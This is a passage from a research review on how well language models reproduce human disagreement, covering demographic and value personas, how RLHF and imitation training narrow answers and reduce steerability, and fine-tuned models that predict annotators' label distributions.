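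The model predicted individual people's answers best in Iceland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden, with mean squared errors of 1.38 to 1.52. It did worst in South Africa, the Philippines, Thailand, Slovenia and India, with errors of 2.12 to 2.55. Yet when the researchers asked the same model directly for each country's average answers, its estimates were most accurate for India and South Africa.

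Combining the personas' answers into one worldwide distribution gave a total variation distance of 0.37 from people's answers. That is closer than repeated sampling (0.55) but not as close as asking the model for the worldwide proportions (0.24). Using personas also required 576,000 answers, while asking for the worldwide proportions took one prompt per question.

### Why a correct average says little about a person

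The ecological fallacy is inferring something about an individual from a fact about their group. Suppose 55% of group A and 45% of group B call a comment offensive. A model that estimates both figures correctly, but gives each person their group's majority answer, will answer "offensive" for everyone in A and nobody in B. Its answers will be correct for 55% of people, barely better than chance, and will turn a difference of 10 percentage points between the groups into one of 100. The model will have stereotyped both groups even though its averages were accurate.

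Instructions can encourage a model to ignore differences between people with the same demographics. Dillion and colleagues told Llama to answer as the participant "likely would", based only on seven demographic facts. Llama should then give the same answer for any two participants who share all seven, even if they disagree.

Models may also be wrong about the group. *Value Portrait* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o predicted that men value conformity and tradition more than women do, while data from real people showed hardly any difference. Averages can hide such errors. In an example from *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, four men and four women rated how offensive they found a Reddit comment about men who make laws on women's bodies, and both groups averaged 2.5 out of 5. The men all chose 2 or 3, but two of the women chose 1, one chose 3 and one chose 5. When the prompt described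 a woman, Llama 70B put 84% of its probability on 1. Four people are too few to show how women in general read the comment, but the model left only 16% for all other ratings, including the 5 from the woman who found it very offensive.

Demographics can help a model predict people's labels only to the extent that they explain the variation in those labels. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, measured this in three datasets of offensiveness labels. Among people who had labelled the same text, no single characteristic explained more than 6.2% of the variation, and on POPQUORN the highest figure was 2.6%. With two groups of equal size and opinion evenly divided overall, 6.2% corresponds to about 62% of one group and 38% of the other calling a text offensive. A model that predicted each group's majority label would still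 be wrong for about 38% of people. Combining characteristics helps somewhat, but *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (2024) found that persona variables explained less than 10% of the variation in many language tasks. Where they explained little, adding them to the prompt had little effect.

Small differences between groups can still be useful for predicting a population. Wang and colleagues write each label as the text's overall level of offensiveness, plus a shift associated with the annotator's demographics, plus a personal remainder that demographics can't explain. If the remainders are independent and have variance σ², the expected squared error for the average of *n* people is

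error in the model's estimate of the average + σ²/*n*.

For one person, the full σ² remains and can hide any improvement, but averaging over 80 people reduces it to σ²/80. This makes the demographics' contribution easier to see, though it doesn't make them more informative.

The table shows this for nine prompted models, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and open models with up to 122 billion parameters. The last two columns compare the share of annotators who called a text offensive with the share the model predicted.

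| What the model worked from | F1, individual labels | Squared error, population share | Rank correlation, population share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.410 | 0.191 | 0.434 |
| Text and demographics | 0.414 | 0.132 | 0.526 |
| The same, with reasoning about how they interact | 0.426 | 0.128 | 0.543 |

Some of the improvement for populations may come from varying the prompt rather than from what the demographics mean. A model that receives only the text will tend to give the same answer for every annotator, so its predicted share will tend towards 0 or 1. Varying the description varies the answers, and Schäfer's placebos suggest that even house numbers might do this. But the models' direct estimates of how a broad population would see each text also became more accurate, which more varied yes-or-no answers can't explain. Asking the models to reason about how the text might affect someone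 with that background helped slightly more than listing the facts.

### Fuller personas

Russo and colleagues tried two ways of describing the person in more detail on their Reddit dilemmas. In the first, they gave the model an age and gender drawn from those that forum users had stated, and the mean gap from human verdicts was 0.29. In the second, they estimated each commenter's age, gender and political leaning from the other forums where that person had posted, and the mean gap was 0.27. The GPT models had gaps of 0.23 to 0.25 with no persona.

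The second version shows how hard it is to avoid group averages. Each forum had scores for how old, feminine and conservative its users typically were, and a commenter's profile was the average of these scores, weighted by how often they had posted in each forum. A young man who often posts about gardening might therefore get the profile of an older woman. The model received the profile as three numbers between −1 and 1, which may be harder to use than a description in words.

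People's own accounts of themselves could avoid this mistake. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) looks at what annotators have revealed about their hobbies, jobs, belongings, attitudes and relationships, partly because adding sociodemographic factors had brought no significant improvement in earlier work. Attitudes are close to statements of values, the kind of description that has produced the best results so far.

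### Sampling values from a population

Russo and colleagues' own method, Dynamic Moral Profiling, gives the model a different set of moral values each time it judges a dilemma. It works in four steps:

1. The researchers count how often each of their 60 values appears in the reasons people gave, across the whole dataset. The resulting list of shares is G₀.
2. For each topic *t*, they model a separate list of shares as G*ₜ* ~ Dirichlet(αG₀).
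3. For each dilemma, they draw as many profiles from its topic's list as there were human verdicts. A profile gives weights to a few values, for example the three most prominent.
4. The model judges the dilemma once with each profile, under instructions to let the profile alone guide its judgement.

A Dirichlet distribution produces random lists of shares that add up to one. Here the lists average out at G₀, and a higher α keeps each list closer to G₀. Autonomy makes up 5.5% of the values people mentioned. With the researchers' α of 10, a topic's share for autonomy has a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points, compared with about 3 for an α of 50.

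The method reduced the average gap by 64.3%, from 22 percentage points for the council of ten models to 8. In the dilemmas where people were most divided, the gap fell from 31 points to 5. The 5-point gap is surprisingly low, since chance alone would leave a gap of about 7 points in an evenly split dilemma even if the model knew the exact human share. Averaging over repeated runs could explain the difference.

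The profiles came from the same human data as the test, and G₀ is based partly on reasons people gave for the dilemmas the model then judged. The profiles contain values rather than verdicts, so they didn't reveal the answers, but they were fitted to how people argue on this forum. The reported result is also for the best α. With the four other settings, the gap ranged from 11.6 to 18.2 points, still below the council's 22.

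A further test gives a better estimate of the benefit because it used 300 dilemmas that weren't used to build the list of values. The gap fell from 24 points to 11, an improvement of 54.2%. Most of the gain carried over to these new dilemmas, but they came from the same forum, so the test doesn't show that the profiles would work for another population.

It is also unclear how much the topics contributed. Changing α from 1 to 50 had a large effect, which would not be expected if the researchers had updated G₀ with each topic's reasons in the standard way, because a topic with thousands of reasons would have outweighed α almost completely. The topic lists may therefore contain more random variation, and less information about the topic, than the method's description suggests.

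Random variation alone is unlikely to explain the whole gain, since the noisiest profiles (α = 1) did worst. Profiles built in the same way from six broad moral foundations brought no improvement, which suggests that specific values such as privacy or parental responsibility guide a model better than "care" or "authority". Testing profiles with the 60 values' frequencies shuffled would show how much the human data add.

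With the profiles, the ten values that models had relied on most fell from 81.6% to 51.3% of the models' value mentions. This drop may not reflect broader moral reasoning, because the prompt supplied the values and the models may have repeated them.

For users who see only one reply, Russo and colleagues merged several profiles into a single answer. A hundred people compared these answers with ordinary ones on five dilemmas each. They rated the merged answers as reflecting more perspectives (4.46 against 4.11 out of 7) but preferred them only 51.6% of the time. Russo and colleagues report this preference as statistically significant, but 258 choices out of 500 is well within what chance would produce.

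### Describing one person's values

Dynamic Moral Profiling imitates a crowd without profiling any particular person. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) profiles individuals. Gemini 1.5 Pro read some of a person's past labels and summarised the values that might explain them. Gemma 2 9B then predicted the person's other labels from the summary. The researchers trained Gemma to use the summaries, so the results show what information a profile contains, not how a model without this training would use it in a prompt.

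They measured the information in a description by how much it reduced the model's prediction error on new people. The error is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the person's actual label. For example, if the error is 1.00 with no description, 0.90 with the person's past labels and 0.93 with a profile written from those labels, the profile keeps 70% of the information in the labels, because it reduces the error by 0.07 and the labels reduce it by 0.10.

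On the four larger datasets, the profiles kept more than 70% of the usable information in the past labels. Demographics usually made no significant difference, even for a hate speech dataset with 18 demographic variables. The exception was a survey of American political opinions, where political affiliation predicted answers well and demographics were more useful than the profiles. Giving the model both the profile and the demographics generally worked best.

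The only moral dataset among the four treats each of about 4,500 values, rights and duties as an annotator instead of using real people's judgements, so a profile only has to recover a value that already has a name. The evidence about real individuals comes from datasets on political opinions, hate speech and toxicity. Some of those profiles describe labelling habits more than values, with phrases such as "High tolerance for offensive language". On the toxicity data, sorting people into two profiles, roughly the tolerant and the sensitive, kept 60% of the usable information.

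These groups explain people's labels better than demographic groups do. On the toxicity data, the two profiles predicted labels better than annotators' countries did. With four profiles, each group contained a similar mix of demographics. But on the political survey, the profiles largely separated liberals from conservatives, even though the model had no information about anyone's politics.

Value descriptions also work with current models and across cultures. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues, 2026) turned respondents' answers to some World Values Survey questions into short descriptions. Twelve models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, used these descriptions to answer other questions from the survey. For most combinations of model and country, value descriptions predicted the national average better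 than the country's name or demographic facts did. The largest improvements were for countries that models usually represent badly, such as Ghana. Describing the answers in words also worked better than listing them as examples.

The answers still varied much less than people's. To correct this, the researchers adjusted the model's probability *p*ₖ for each answer *k*:

*q*ₖ ∝ *p*ₖ^(1/*T*) exp(β*r*ₖ),

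where *r*ₖ is the answer's position on the scale, *T* is the temperature, and β keeps the average answer where it was. They chose *T* using people's answers to the other questions. This brought the spread much closer to the human one, but it means that the final distributions depended on human data about disagreement as well as on the descriptions.

### What the descriptions cost

A value profile helps a model predict a particular person's response to an offensive text more than demographic facts do. For political questions, political affiliation may be enough. Demographics can also improve estimates for a whole population, but asking the model for the proportion of people who would give each answer takes less computation and was more accurate in the family survey.

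A short questionnaire is enough to collect demographic facts, although many people prefer to keep their religion and politics private. Value descriptions need much more data. Dynamic Moral Profiling used the written reasons behind more than 50,000 verdicts, and Abels and colleagues needed individual survey answers from each country. Sorensen and colleagues needed each person's past labels, which could also have gone straight into the prompt as examples. A profile loses some of the information in those examples, but the person can read it and correct it.

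Inferred profiles carry their own privacy risk. Someone who labels 50 comments has not agreed to let a company work out their moral outlook. The profile may also be wrong, because different values could explain the same labels. Sorensen and colleagues suggest sorting people into a few broad profiles, or letting them write their own after an interview. A self-written profile would require no past labels and let people choose what to reveal, but the experiments with real annotators used only inferred profiles.

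## Does post-training make models worse at taking other perspectives?

Post-training usually narrows the answers a model gives by default, and can also make it worse at answering from another point of view on request. A narrow default can be harmless if the model keeps that ability. For example, an assistant that knows nothing about a user may suggest a recipe with meat, as long as it switches when the user mentions being vegan. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer call the two effects "default collapse" and "steerability loss" in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026). Their October 2026 experiments show that one-sided training can cause both. Released models show a milder loss, and in both cases further training can reverse much of the damage.

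### How a small reward advantage becomes a large one

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model to give the preferred answers higher scores. They then adjust the language model so that its answers earn high scores, with a penalty for moving away from the base model. Take a question with two possible answers, A and B. Let *a* be the base model's probability of A, *p* the new probability, and Δ the amount by which A's reward exceeds B's. Apart from a constant, training maximises

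*p*Δ − (1/β) [*p* ln(*p*/*a*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *a*))].

The first term grows as the model gives A more often. The expression in square brackets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the base model's. The penalty on this divergence is heavy when β is small, which keeps the model close to the base model. With a large β, even a small reward advantage can change the model's answers a great deal.

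At the maximum, the derivative with respect to *p* is zero, which gives

Δ = (1/β) [ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) − ln(*a*/(1 − *a*))].

Solving for the new odds gives

*p*/(1 − *p*) = *a*/(1 − *a*) × exp(βΔ).

Training therefore multiplies the odds of the better-rewarded view by exp(βΔ). If the odds start even, with Δ = 0.1 and β = 50, they become exp(5), or about 148 to 1. The model then gives A more than 99% of the time, even though B's reward is only slightly lower.

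A very slight majority of raters can produce an advantage of that size. Researchers usually train reward models on the assumption that if a share *s* of raters prefers A, then Δ = ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)). The table shows how often the trained model would give A if the base model were equally likely to give either answer.

| Raters who prefer A | Reward advantage Δ | β = 1 | β = 10 | β = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
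| 51% | 0.04 | 51% | 60% | 88% |
| 52.5% | 0.10 | 52.5% | 73% | 99.3% |
| 55% | 0.20 | 55% | 88% | over 99.9% |
| 75% | 1.10 | 75% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, showed that the trained model reproduces the raters' split only if β is 1 and the base model has no preference. (They define β inversely, as the weight of the penalty.) If the base model gives A 80% of the time and 60% of raters prefer A, the trained model gives A 86% of the time even when β is 1. They call the extreme case, where the minority's preference practically disappears, "preference collapse".

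Better optimisation would not prevent this, because a narrow distribution maximises the objective. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026) argues this for common settings, including weak penalties and answers that earn equal rewards. Two answers with equal rewards keep the relative odds they had in the base model, because a reward difference of zero multiplies those odds by exp(0), which is 1. An answer that was much rarer than another before training therefore stays much rarer, even if both earn high rewards. Stopping training early reduces the narrowing, but Xiao and colleagues note that it does not change which distribution maximises the objective.

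### Training models toward one side

The formula describes a model's default answers but doesn't show whether the model could still take the other side if asked. Dierking and colleagues tested this with CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions. GPT-4 wrote the questions, and research students checked them. Each question offers two reasonable actions from opposite ends of one of six cultural-value dimensions.

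| Dimension | One pole | Opposite pole |
|---|---|---|
| Power distance | Question a team leader you disagree with | Defer to the leader's judgement |
| Individualism | Put obligations to the group first | Put personal choice first |
| Uncertainty avoidance | Leave travel plans open | Fix the itinerary in advance |
| Achievement | Value relationships and work-life balance | Value career standing and pay |
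| Long-term orientation | Favour nearer-term outcomes | Favour persistence and thrift for later benefits |
| Indulgence | Limit enjoyment through social norms | Allow people to enjoy life freely |

The researchers trained a separate copy of each model toward each pole, for 12 runs per model. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 on the chosen answers. They also trained Llama 3.1 with a reward model, and GPT-4.1 mini with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which pursues the same objective without a separate reward model. They trained on 1,417 questions and tested on the other 1,536, including every question about work and family, so that the test covered topics absent from training.

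Each model then took three tests:

- Default: the model answers a question with no perspective in the prompt.
- Steering: the prompt describes one pole as a principle and orders the model to follow it without exception. A question counts as a success only if the model follows both poles when told to.
- Recognition: the prompt describes one pole and asks which of the two actions fits it better. Again, the model must be right for both poles.

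The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 after fine-tuning. The last column covers a repair the researchers tried afterwards. The default starts at 50% because it averages runs toward opposite poles.

| Test questions on which the model… | Before training | After one-sided training | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| chooses the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| follows both sides on request | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
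| recognises both sides' answers | 76% | 11% | 94% |

The other two models followed the same pattern. The loss was just as severe on work and family questions, so the models had learned to favour a value and not only particular answers. After 48 of roughly 1,300 to 1,500 training steps, Llama 3.1 already followed both sides on only 27% of the questions.

The loss was much smaller in free text. The researchers removed the two options, asked Llama 3.1 to explain its view, and had another language model rate each answer from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral and 7 is full agreement with the requested side. When the prompt requested the side opposed to training, the average rating fell from 6.28 before training to 5.12 after. The models that almost never picked the opposing option from a list could still, on average, argue for it in their own words. Their default view also shifted toward the trained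 side in free text, from 4.00 to 6.09.

The DPO experiments show that a model can have a narrow default without losing much steerability. GPT-4.1 mini's default moved almost completely to the trained side at every value of β, but at β = 0.5 the model still followed both sides on more than 80% of questions, compared with less than 25% at β = 20. A developer who wants a firm default could therefore keep most of the steerability by training with a lower β.

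The evidence from reward-model training is less clear. Llama 3.1 chose the trained side by default on 52% of questions at β = 5, 69% at β = 20, and 86% to 96% at β = 50 and above. On the multiple-choice test, steerability also fell faster at higher values of β. In free text it fell at every value, but the models trained with the weakest pressure were the least steerable at the end. Some of the multiple-choice scores are also based on only a small share of the models' probability. At β = 10, the trained models put only 13% on the two answer letters, and the score depends on which letter got more of that 13%.

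### Raters who disagree

To simulate divided raters, Dierking and colleagues also trained reward models with the preferred answer reversed on a random 25% or 45% of the questions. At β = 1,000, the strongest setting, the language model chose the majority's side by default on 93% of test questions with a 75/25 split, no lower than the 92% with unanimous raters. With a 55/45 split, the figure fell to 70%.

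So a three-quarters majority had the same effect as unanimity, as the formula predicts, but the small majority was amplified less than the formula suggests. The reward models are the likely reason. With a 75/25 split, the standard assumption implies a reward advantage of 1.10, but the typical advantages were only 0.03 to 0.26. The reward models still gave the majority's answer the higher reward on most questions, including new ones, and a high β turns even small advantages into near-certainty. With a 55/45 split, the typical advantage was 0.01 or less, and on many questions the minority's answer got the higher reward. Each reward model had trained for only six or seven steps, so longer training might have made the rewards reflect the small majority more reliably.

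### How far the experiment applies

Companies train assistants toward many aims at once rather than toward one pole of one value, and they also train them to follow instructions, which may protect steerability. Dierking and colleagues present their setup as a way to isolate the effect of one-sided pressure, not as a description of released models. They trained each configuration only once, so the paper doesn't show how much the results would vary between runs.

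The six dimensions come from the social psychologist Geert Hofstede, whose framework is contested. He derived the original dimensions from differences between countries, and values that go together across countries don't always go together within individual people. This would be a serious problem for a study of real cultures, but it matters less here because the experiment only needs pairs of answers that differ consistently. However, six dimensions can't represent moral disagreement in general, and the experiments did not test judgements of emotion.

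A smaller experiment used real disagreements from surveys by the Pew Research Center. The researchers kept political questions on which most very liberal Democrats and most very conservative Republicans gave opposite answers, and trained models toward one group or the other. The share of test questions on which a model followed both groups fell from 46% to 31%. The loss was smaller than on CDEval, partly because the model was already hard to steer before training.

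### Whether the model can't or won't take the other side

Dierking and colleagues call it a "can't" failure when a model cannot tell which answer fits a requested view, and a "won't" failure when it identifies the right answer but does not give it. The recognition test is meant to separate the two by using the same principles, questions and options as the steering test and changing only the task. On most questions where steering failed, the model also failed to recognise the right answer. On a smaller set, it recognised the answer but did not choose it.

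The researchers then tried to repair recognition alone by training the 12 one-sided Llama 3.1 models further on recognition questions about both poles, without asking them to adopt a view. Recognition and steering both rose from near zero to over 90% on the test questions after a few steps. The default mostly stayed where the earlier training had put it. The main exception was the model trained to favour nearer-term outcomes, which now chose that side on only 35% of questions. In free text, steering recovered to slightly above its original level, although some of the repaired models produced many unusable answers.

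This suggests that the one-sided training mostly blocked the ability rather than erasing it, and is weaker evidence that the models stopped understanding the other side. During training, the models saw questions with two actions and learned to choose the same side every time. A model that carried this habit into the recognition test would choose that side even when the prompt described the other, and would fail without having lost any understanding. The free-text results fit this explanation, since the models could still argue for the other side when they didn't have to choose between two actions.

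Dierking and colleagues do not claim that lost recognition causes lost steerability. The recognition and steering prompts are worded alike, so training on one may transfer to the other. In the political survey experiment, recognition rose from 13% to 33% during one-sided training while steerability fell. Recognition training still raised recognition to 64% and steerability to 66%.

### What released models lose

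In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) looked for the same loss in released models by comparing the base and post-trained versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B. They tested steerability by giving the model examples instead of a stated principle. The prompt contains several answers from one person, or several draws from one source, and the model has to predict the next one.

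Post-training significantly reduced accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and improved it in only seven. Two of those seven involved predicting which chatbot reply a person would prefer, which is close to what post-training teaches. As a control, the researchers ran the same test on eight ordinary benchmarks with correct answers. On these, post-training improved accuracy in eight of 24 comparisons and reduced it in two. The post-trained models could still learn a task from examples, but they were worse at using examples to infer a person's perspective.

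The next table shows how large the losses were. The first two measures come from predicting individual people's answers to the World Values Survey. The third is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's answers and people's answers to international opinion questions. Each cell gives the base model's result, then the post-trained model's.

| Model | Accuracy | Loss | Divergence from public opinion |
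|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 42.1% → 40.4% | 1.50 → 4.10 | 0.094 → 0.270 |
| Qwen3 14B | 41.1% → 40.6% | 1.74 → 4.35 | 0.088 → 0.274 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.6% → 39.4% | 1.57 → 1.76 | 0.108 → 0.163 |

Loss is the average of −ln *p*, as in the value-profile experiments. Gemma's loss rose from 1.50 to 4.10, which means that the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to people's real answers fell from about 22% to under 2%. Its accuracy, however, fell by less than two percentage points. On this survey, post-training barely changed which answer the models rated most likely, but it made two of them far too confident in that answer.

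Across seven datasets, post-trained models' answer probabilities were further from the target distribution than their base models' in 20 of 21 comparisons. The exception was a task about random draws from an urn, which doesn't involve human opinion. The comparisons didn't ask models to state what share of people would give each answer, so post-trained models may still be able to do that.

The comparison can't show which part of post-training makes models worse at this, because a released model differs from its base version in many ways. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that post-training may give models priors too strong for examples to override. That would fit the experiments with emotion and moral labels, in which models' answers leaned toward their priors. They also suggest that the models may have trained too heavily on tasks with one right answer.

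### Where the variety disappears

Olmo 3 is an open model family whose developers published the model after every stage of training, so each stage can be studied separately. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks from 13 versions of the model, each with seven billion weights. They measured how much the answers differed in meaning by the average distance between their embeddings. The table shows each stage's effect as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

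| Version | Imitating example answers | Learning from preferences | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Most of the loss of diversity came from imitation training, before any reward was involved. The formula for reward training doesn't cover this stage, in which a model learns to copy example answers and becomes narrow if they are narrow. The Think version learned from about 2.3 million examples written by two other models. The Instruct version started from Think's imitation stage and then trained on answers from more sources, which restored some of the diversity. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the choice of training data largely determines when diversity disappears. However, the versions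 also differ in other ways, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the number of sources.

Reinforcement learning alone removed little diversity, but the RL-Zero models were also much less capable, solving 50% to 61% of a set of school mathematics problems compared with 93% for Think. Turning off Think's written reasoning did not restore the diversity, so the loss of diversity was already in the weights.

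Think's losses were largest on two tasks that the researchers discuss as tests of value pluralism. It lost 78% on PRISM, a set of conversations that includes contested topics, and 79% on TruthfulQA. The TruthfulQA figure is weak evidence of lost perspectives, because the questions are about common misconceptions and have correct answers.

Even on PRISM, less varied answers don't necessarily mean fewer points of view, because differently worded answers can defend the same position and similarly worded ones can disagree on the point that matters. Think's answers on PRISM were similarly worded but still contradicted one another fairly often, more often than Instruct's did. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether Think's contradictions reflected different positions or plain inconsistency. Their results show where variety disappears but don't identify whose views are lost.

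### Training that leaves room for several views

Developers could reduce the narrowing by training less, but would lose some of the helpful behaviour that post-training adds. Xiao and colleagues instead changed the penalty to reward varied answers, and proved that the ideal result then matches the split among raters. In their experiments, this reduced the mismatch with the reward model's preferences by about 29% for Llama 2 7B and 41% for OPT-1.3B, both small, older models.

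Dierking and colleagues let the developer choose the mix of views. For each question where several views are reasonable, the developer sets a target *q*, such as 60% for view A and 40% for view B. Training then maximises the usual objective on the condition that the model's own mix stays within a set distance of *q*. They prove that the best solution has a simple form. If an answer *y* expresses view *s*, its probability is

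π(*y*) = π_R(*y*) × *p*(*s*)/*p*_R(*s*),

where π_R(*y*) is the answer's probability under ordinary reward training, *p*_R(*s*) is how often that training would produce view *s*, and *p*(*s*) is how often the new solution does. The fraction is the same for every answer that expresses the same view, so only the frequencies of the views change. If ordinary training made a polite defence of B twice as likely as a blunt one, it remains twice as likely.

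A second result gives the new frequencies:

*p*(*s*) ∝ *p*_R(*s*)^(1−α) *q*(*s*)^α, with α = β/(β + η).

A smaller η pulls the model more strongly toward the target. In the earlier example, with even starting odds, Δ = 0.1 and β = 50, the model gives A 99.3% of the time after ordinary training. With a 60/40 target and η = 1, it gives A 62% of the time. For a fixed η, raising β can't drive B's probability to zero, but a large enough reward advantage can still make B very rare.

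The proofs treat each question separately and assume that every answer expresses one view. The practical version, called stance-distribution matching, has to estimate the mix of views. A language model acting as a judge first identifies which prompts involve the chosen value. The model in training writes eight answers to each of those prompts, and the judge rates each answer on a seven-point scale between the two poles. An answer earns extra reward if its position has been too rare in recent answers and loses reward if it has been too common.

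This version pools the answers to all the relevant prompts, so a model could meet a 50/50 target by always taking one side on half of the questions and the other side on the rest. Dierking and colleagues consider a pooled target more natural for an assistant, but it would not make the model match how people divide over a particular dilemma.

They tested the method in two runs with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, rewarding one end of one dimension while setting a target mix for another.

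| Rewarded value | Rewarded pole by default | Value with a target mix | Divergence from the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement | 43% → 97% | Power distance | 0.58 → 0.24 |
| Indulgence | 82% → 91% | Individualism | 1.12 → 0.67 |

Both models moved closer to the target while the reward still had its intended effect. In the second run, the improvement came mainly because the model gave fewer neutral answers, which the target did not allow. The same judge supplied the training signal and scored the results, so another judge might find less improvement. The researchers also did not test whether the method preserves steerability. The method addresses the model's default answers, and a model with a balanced default could still be bad at answering from a requested view.

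Spectrum Tuning targets steerability more directly. Sorensen and colleagues collected more than 90 tasks, many based on individual people's opinions, preferences and labels. Each training sequence contains a task description followed by a series of answers from the same person or source, in random order. The model learns to predict each answer from the description and any earlier answers. For the first answer it has only the description, so it does best by spreading its probability over all the answers people might plausibly give. As more answers appear, it has to adjust its predictions to that person or source.

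The researchers applied this to the three base models and tested the tuned models on data from new sources. The tuned models were usually as steerable as the base models. Their probabilities were closer to the target distribution than the base models' in ten of 21 comparisons, equally close in ten and further away in one. They generally did worse than the ordinary post-trained models on standard benchmarks, and the method doesn't train them to chat.

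Sorensen and colleagues also applied the method to models that had already been post-trained. This reduced the average divergence from 0.228 to 0.069, the same as when they started from the base models, and removed most of the extra loss on multiple-choice questions. As with the recognition repair, a fairly small amount of further training recovered much of what the models had lost in post-training. It is not yet clear whether a model can keep that improvement and remain a good assistant.

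## Can training on individual people's labels close the gap?

Training on individual people's labels narrows the gap. Small models trained on these labels often match human disagreement better than much larger models that are only prompted. Most of the gains appear on new texts from the same dataset, labelled by the same people. There is less evidence that these gains carry over to other topics, and the main studies did not test models on people whose labels were absent from the training data.

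### Designs and the data they need

The simplest approach is to train a model to predict how labels are distributed for each text. The developer needs several labels per text but doesn't need to know who gave them. The model can then predict that 40% of people would disagree with a judgement, but not which people.

Other designs predict each annotator separately. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, compared three versions built on BERT, which turns each text into a list of 768 numbers:

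- Ensemble: a complete copy of BERT for each annotator, which is expensive to train.
- Multi-label: one shared BERT with a single output layer that gives one answer per annotator.
- Multi-task: one shared BERT with a separate small output layer for each annotator.

Each person has labelled only some of the texts, so training ignores the missing labels. In the multi-task version, the shared part of the model learns from everyone's labels, and each output layer learns from one person's. On seven yes-or-no tasks (hate speech and six GoEmotions emotions), this version predicted the majority label as well as or better than a model trained on majority labels. The variation among its predictions for different annotators also tracked real disagreement more closely than conventional measures of model uncertainty did.

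This design needs annotator identities and many labels from each person. The 18 annotators of the hate speech dataset labelled an average of about 4,800 posts each. A new annotator has no output layer, so the model can't predict their labels without further training.

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) borrows methods from recommender systems, which predict how a particular viewer would rate a film. The developer specifies a jury, for example six men and six women. The system repeatedly draws matching annotators from the dataset, predicts each one's rating and combines the results. When 18 moderators of online communities chose juries for judging toxic comments, their choices changed the verdict on 14% of comments. The system's average error on individual jurors' ratings was 0.62, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that predicts the aggregated label.

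*Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) clusters annotators who tend to agree and models each cluster instead of each person. It reports better results than both majority voting and individual models, with less training. Each cluster provides more labels to train on than one person does, but it may poorly represent someone with unusual judgements.

Modular Pluralism, which Feng, Sorensen and colleagues published in 2024, combines models of whole communities. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, describes how a further model merges their answers, with weights for how much of the population each community represents. In the ideal case, the result is

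P(*y* | *x*) = Σ *w*_g P_g(*y* | *x*),

where *w*_g is the share of community *g* in the population and P_g is the distribution from its model. Jo objects that the method assumes each model represents its community well, which is hard to check. Suppose that 70% of one community and 60% of another of equal size call an act wrong. The correct combined share is 65%, but if each model always gives its community's most common answer, the combination gives 100%.

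A developer can also train a model to learn from a rater's examples in the prompt, as in Spectrum Tuning. In principle, the model can then adapt to a new person from only a few dozen labels, without any change to its weights. The system that won the 2025 competition on annotator disagreement used Spectrum Tuning as its first stage.

### Small trained models against large prompted ones

In 2025, Ni and colleagues tested the simplest design against large models. They trained ModernBERT and DeBERTa on 2,000 texts each for emotion and hate speech and 1,250 for chatbot replies. The table shows the models' mean absolute gap from the annotators. The large-model column gives the best result among models with 8 to 671 billion weights.

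| Label | Texts | ModernBERT | DeBERTa | Best large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive emotion | Divided | 0.148 | 0.166 | 0.178 |
| Negative emotion | Divided | 0.153 | 0.191 | 0.159 |
| Ambiguous emotion | Divided | 0.138 | 0.153 | 0.156 |
| Hate speech | Divided | 0.246 | 0.256 | 0.170 |
| Better chatbot reply | Divided | 0.094 | 0.109 | 0.180 |
| Positive emotion | Random | 0.187 | 0.178 | 0.201 |
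| Negative emotion | Random | 0.180 | 0.168 | 0.214 |
| Ambiguous emotion | Random | 0.198 | 0.186 | 0.230 |
| Hate speech | Random | 0.141 | 0.115 | 0.135 |
| Better chatbot reply | Random | 0.269 | 0.272 | 0.230 |

On the divided emotion comments, ModernBERT's gap was about 0.15, compared with 0.16 to 0.18 for the best large models. Each comment had at most five annotators and at least two dissenters, so the human share was always 40%, 50% or 60%. A program that always answered "50%" would therefore have done better than any of these models, with a gap of at most 0.10.

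A model can score well on divided texts without identifying them, as ModernBERT did on the chatbot replies. Its gap was smallest there, but on random replies the correlation between its variance and the annotators' was 0.003. It could not predict which replies people would disagree about, and its estimates probably stayed near the middle throughout.

The random emotion comments give stronger evidence that training helps. DeBERTa had a smaller gap than the best large model on all three emotion sets and was better at identifying the comments that divide people. Its variance correlation was 0.53 for negative emotions, 0.34 for positive ones and 0.29 for ambiguous ones, compared with 0.44, 0.27 and 0.18 for the best large models. This comparison favours the large models, because their figures are the best of up to 30 combinations of model, prompt and type of reasoning, picked after the test.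 The result agrees with the earlier comparison in which RoBERTa, fine-tuned on GoEmotions, beat four prompted models.

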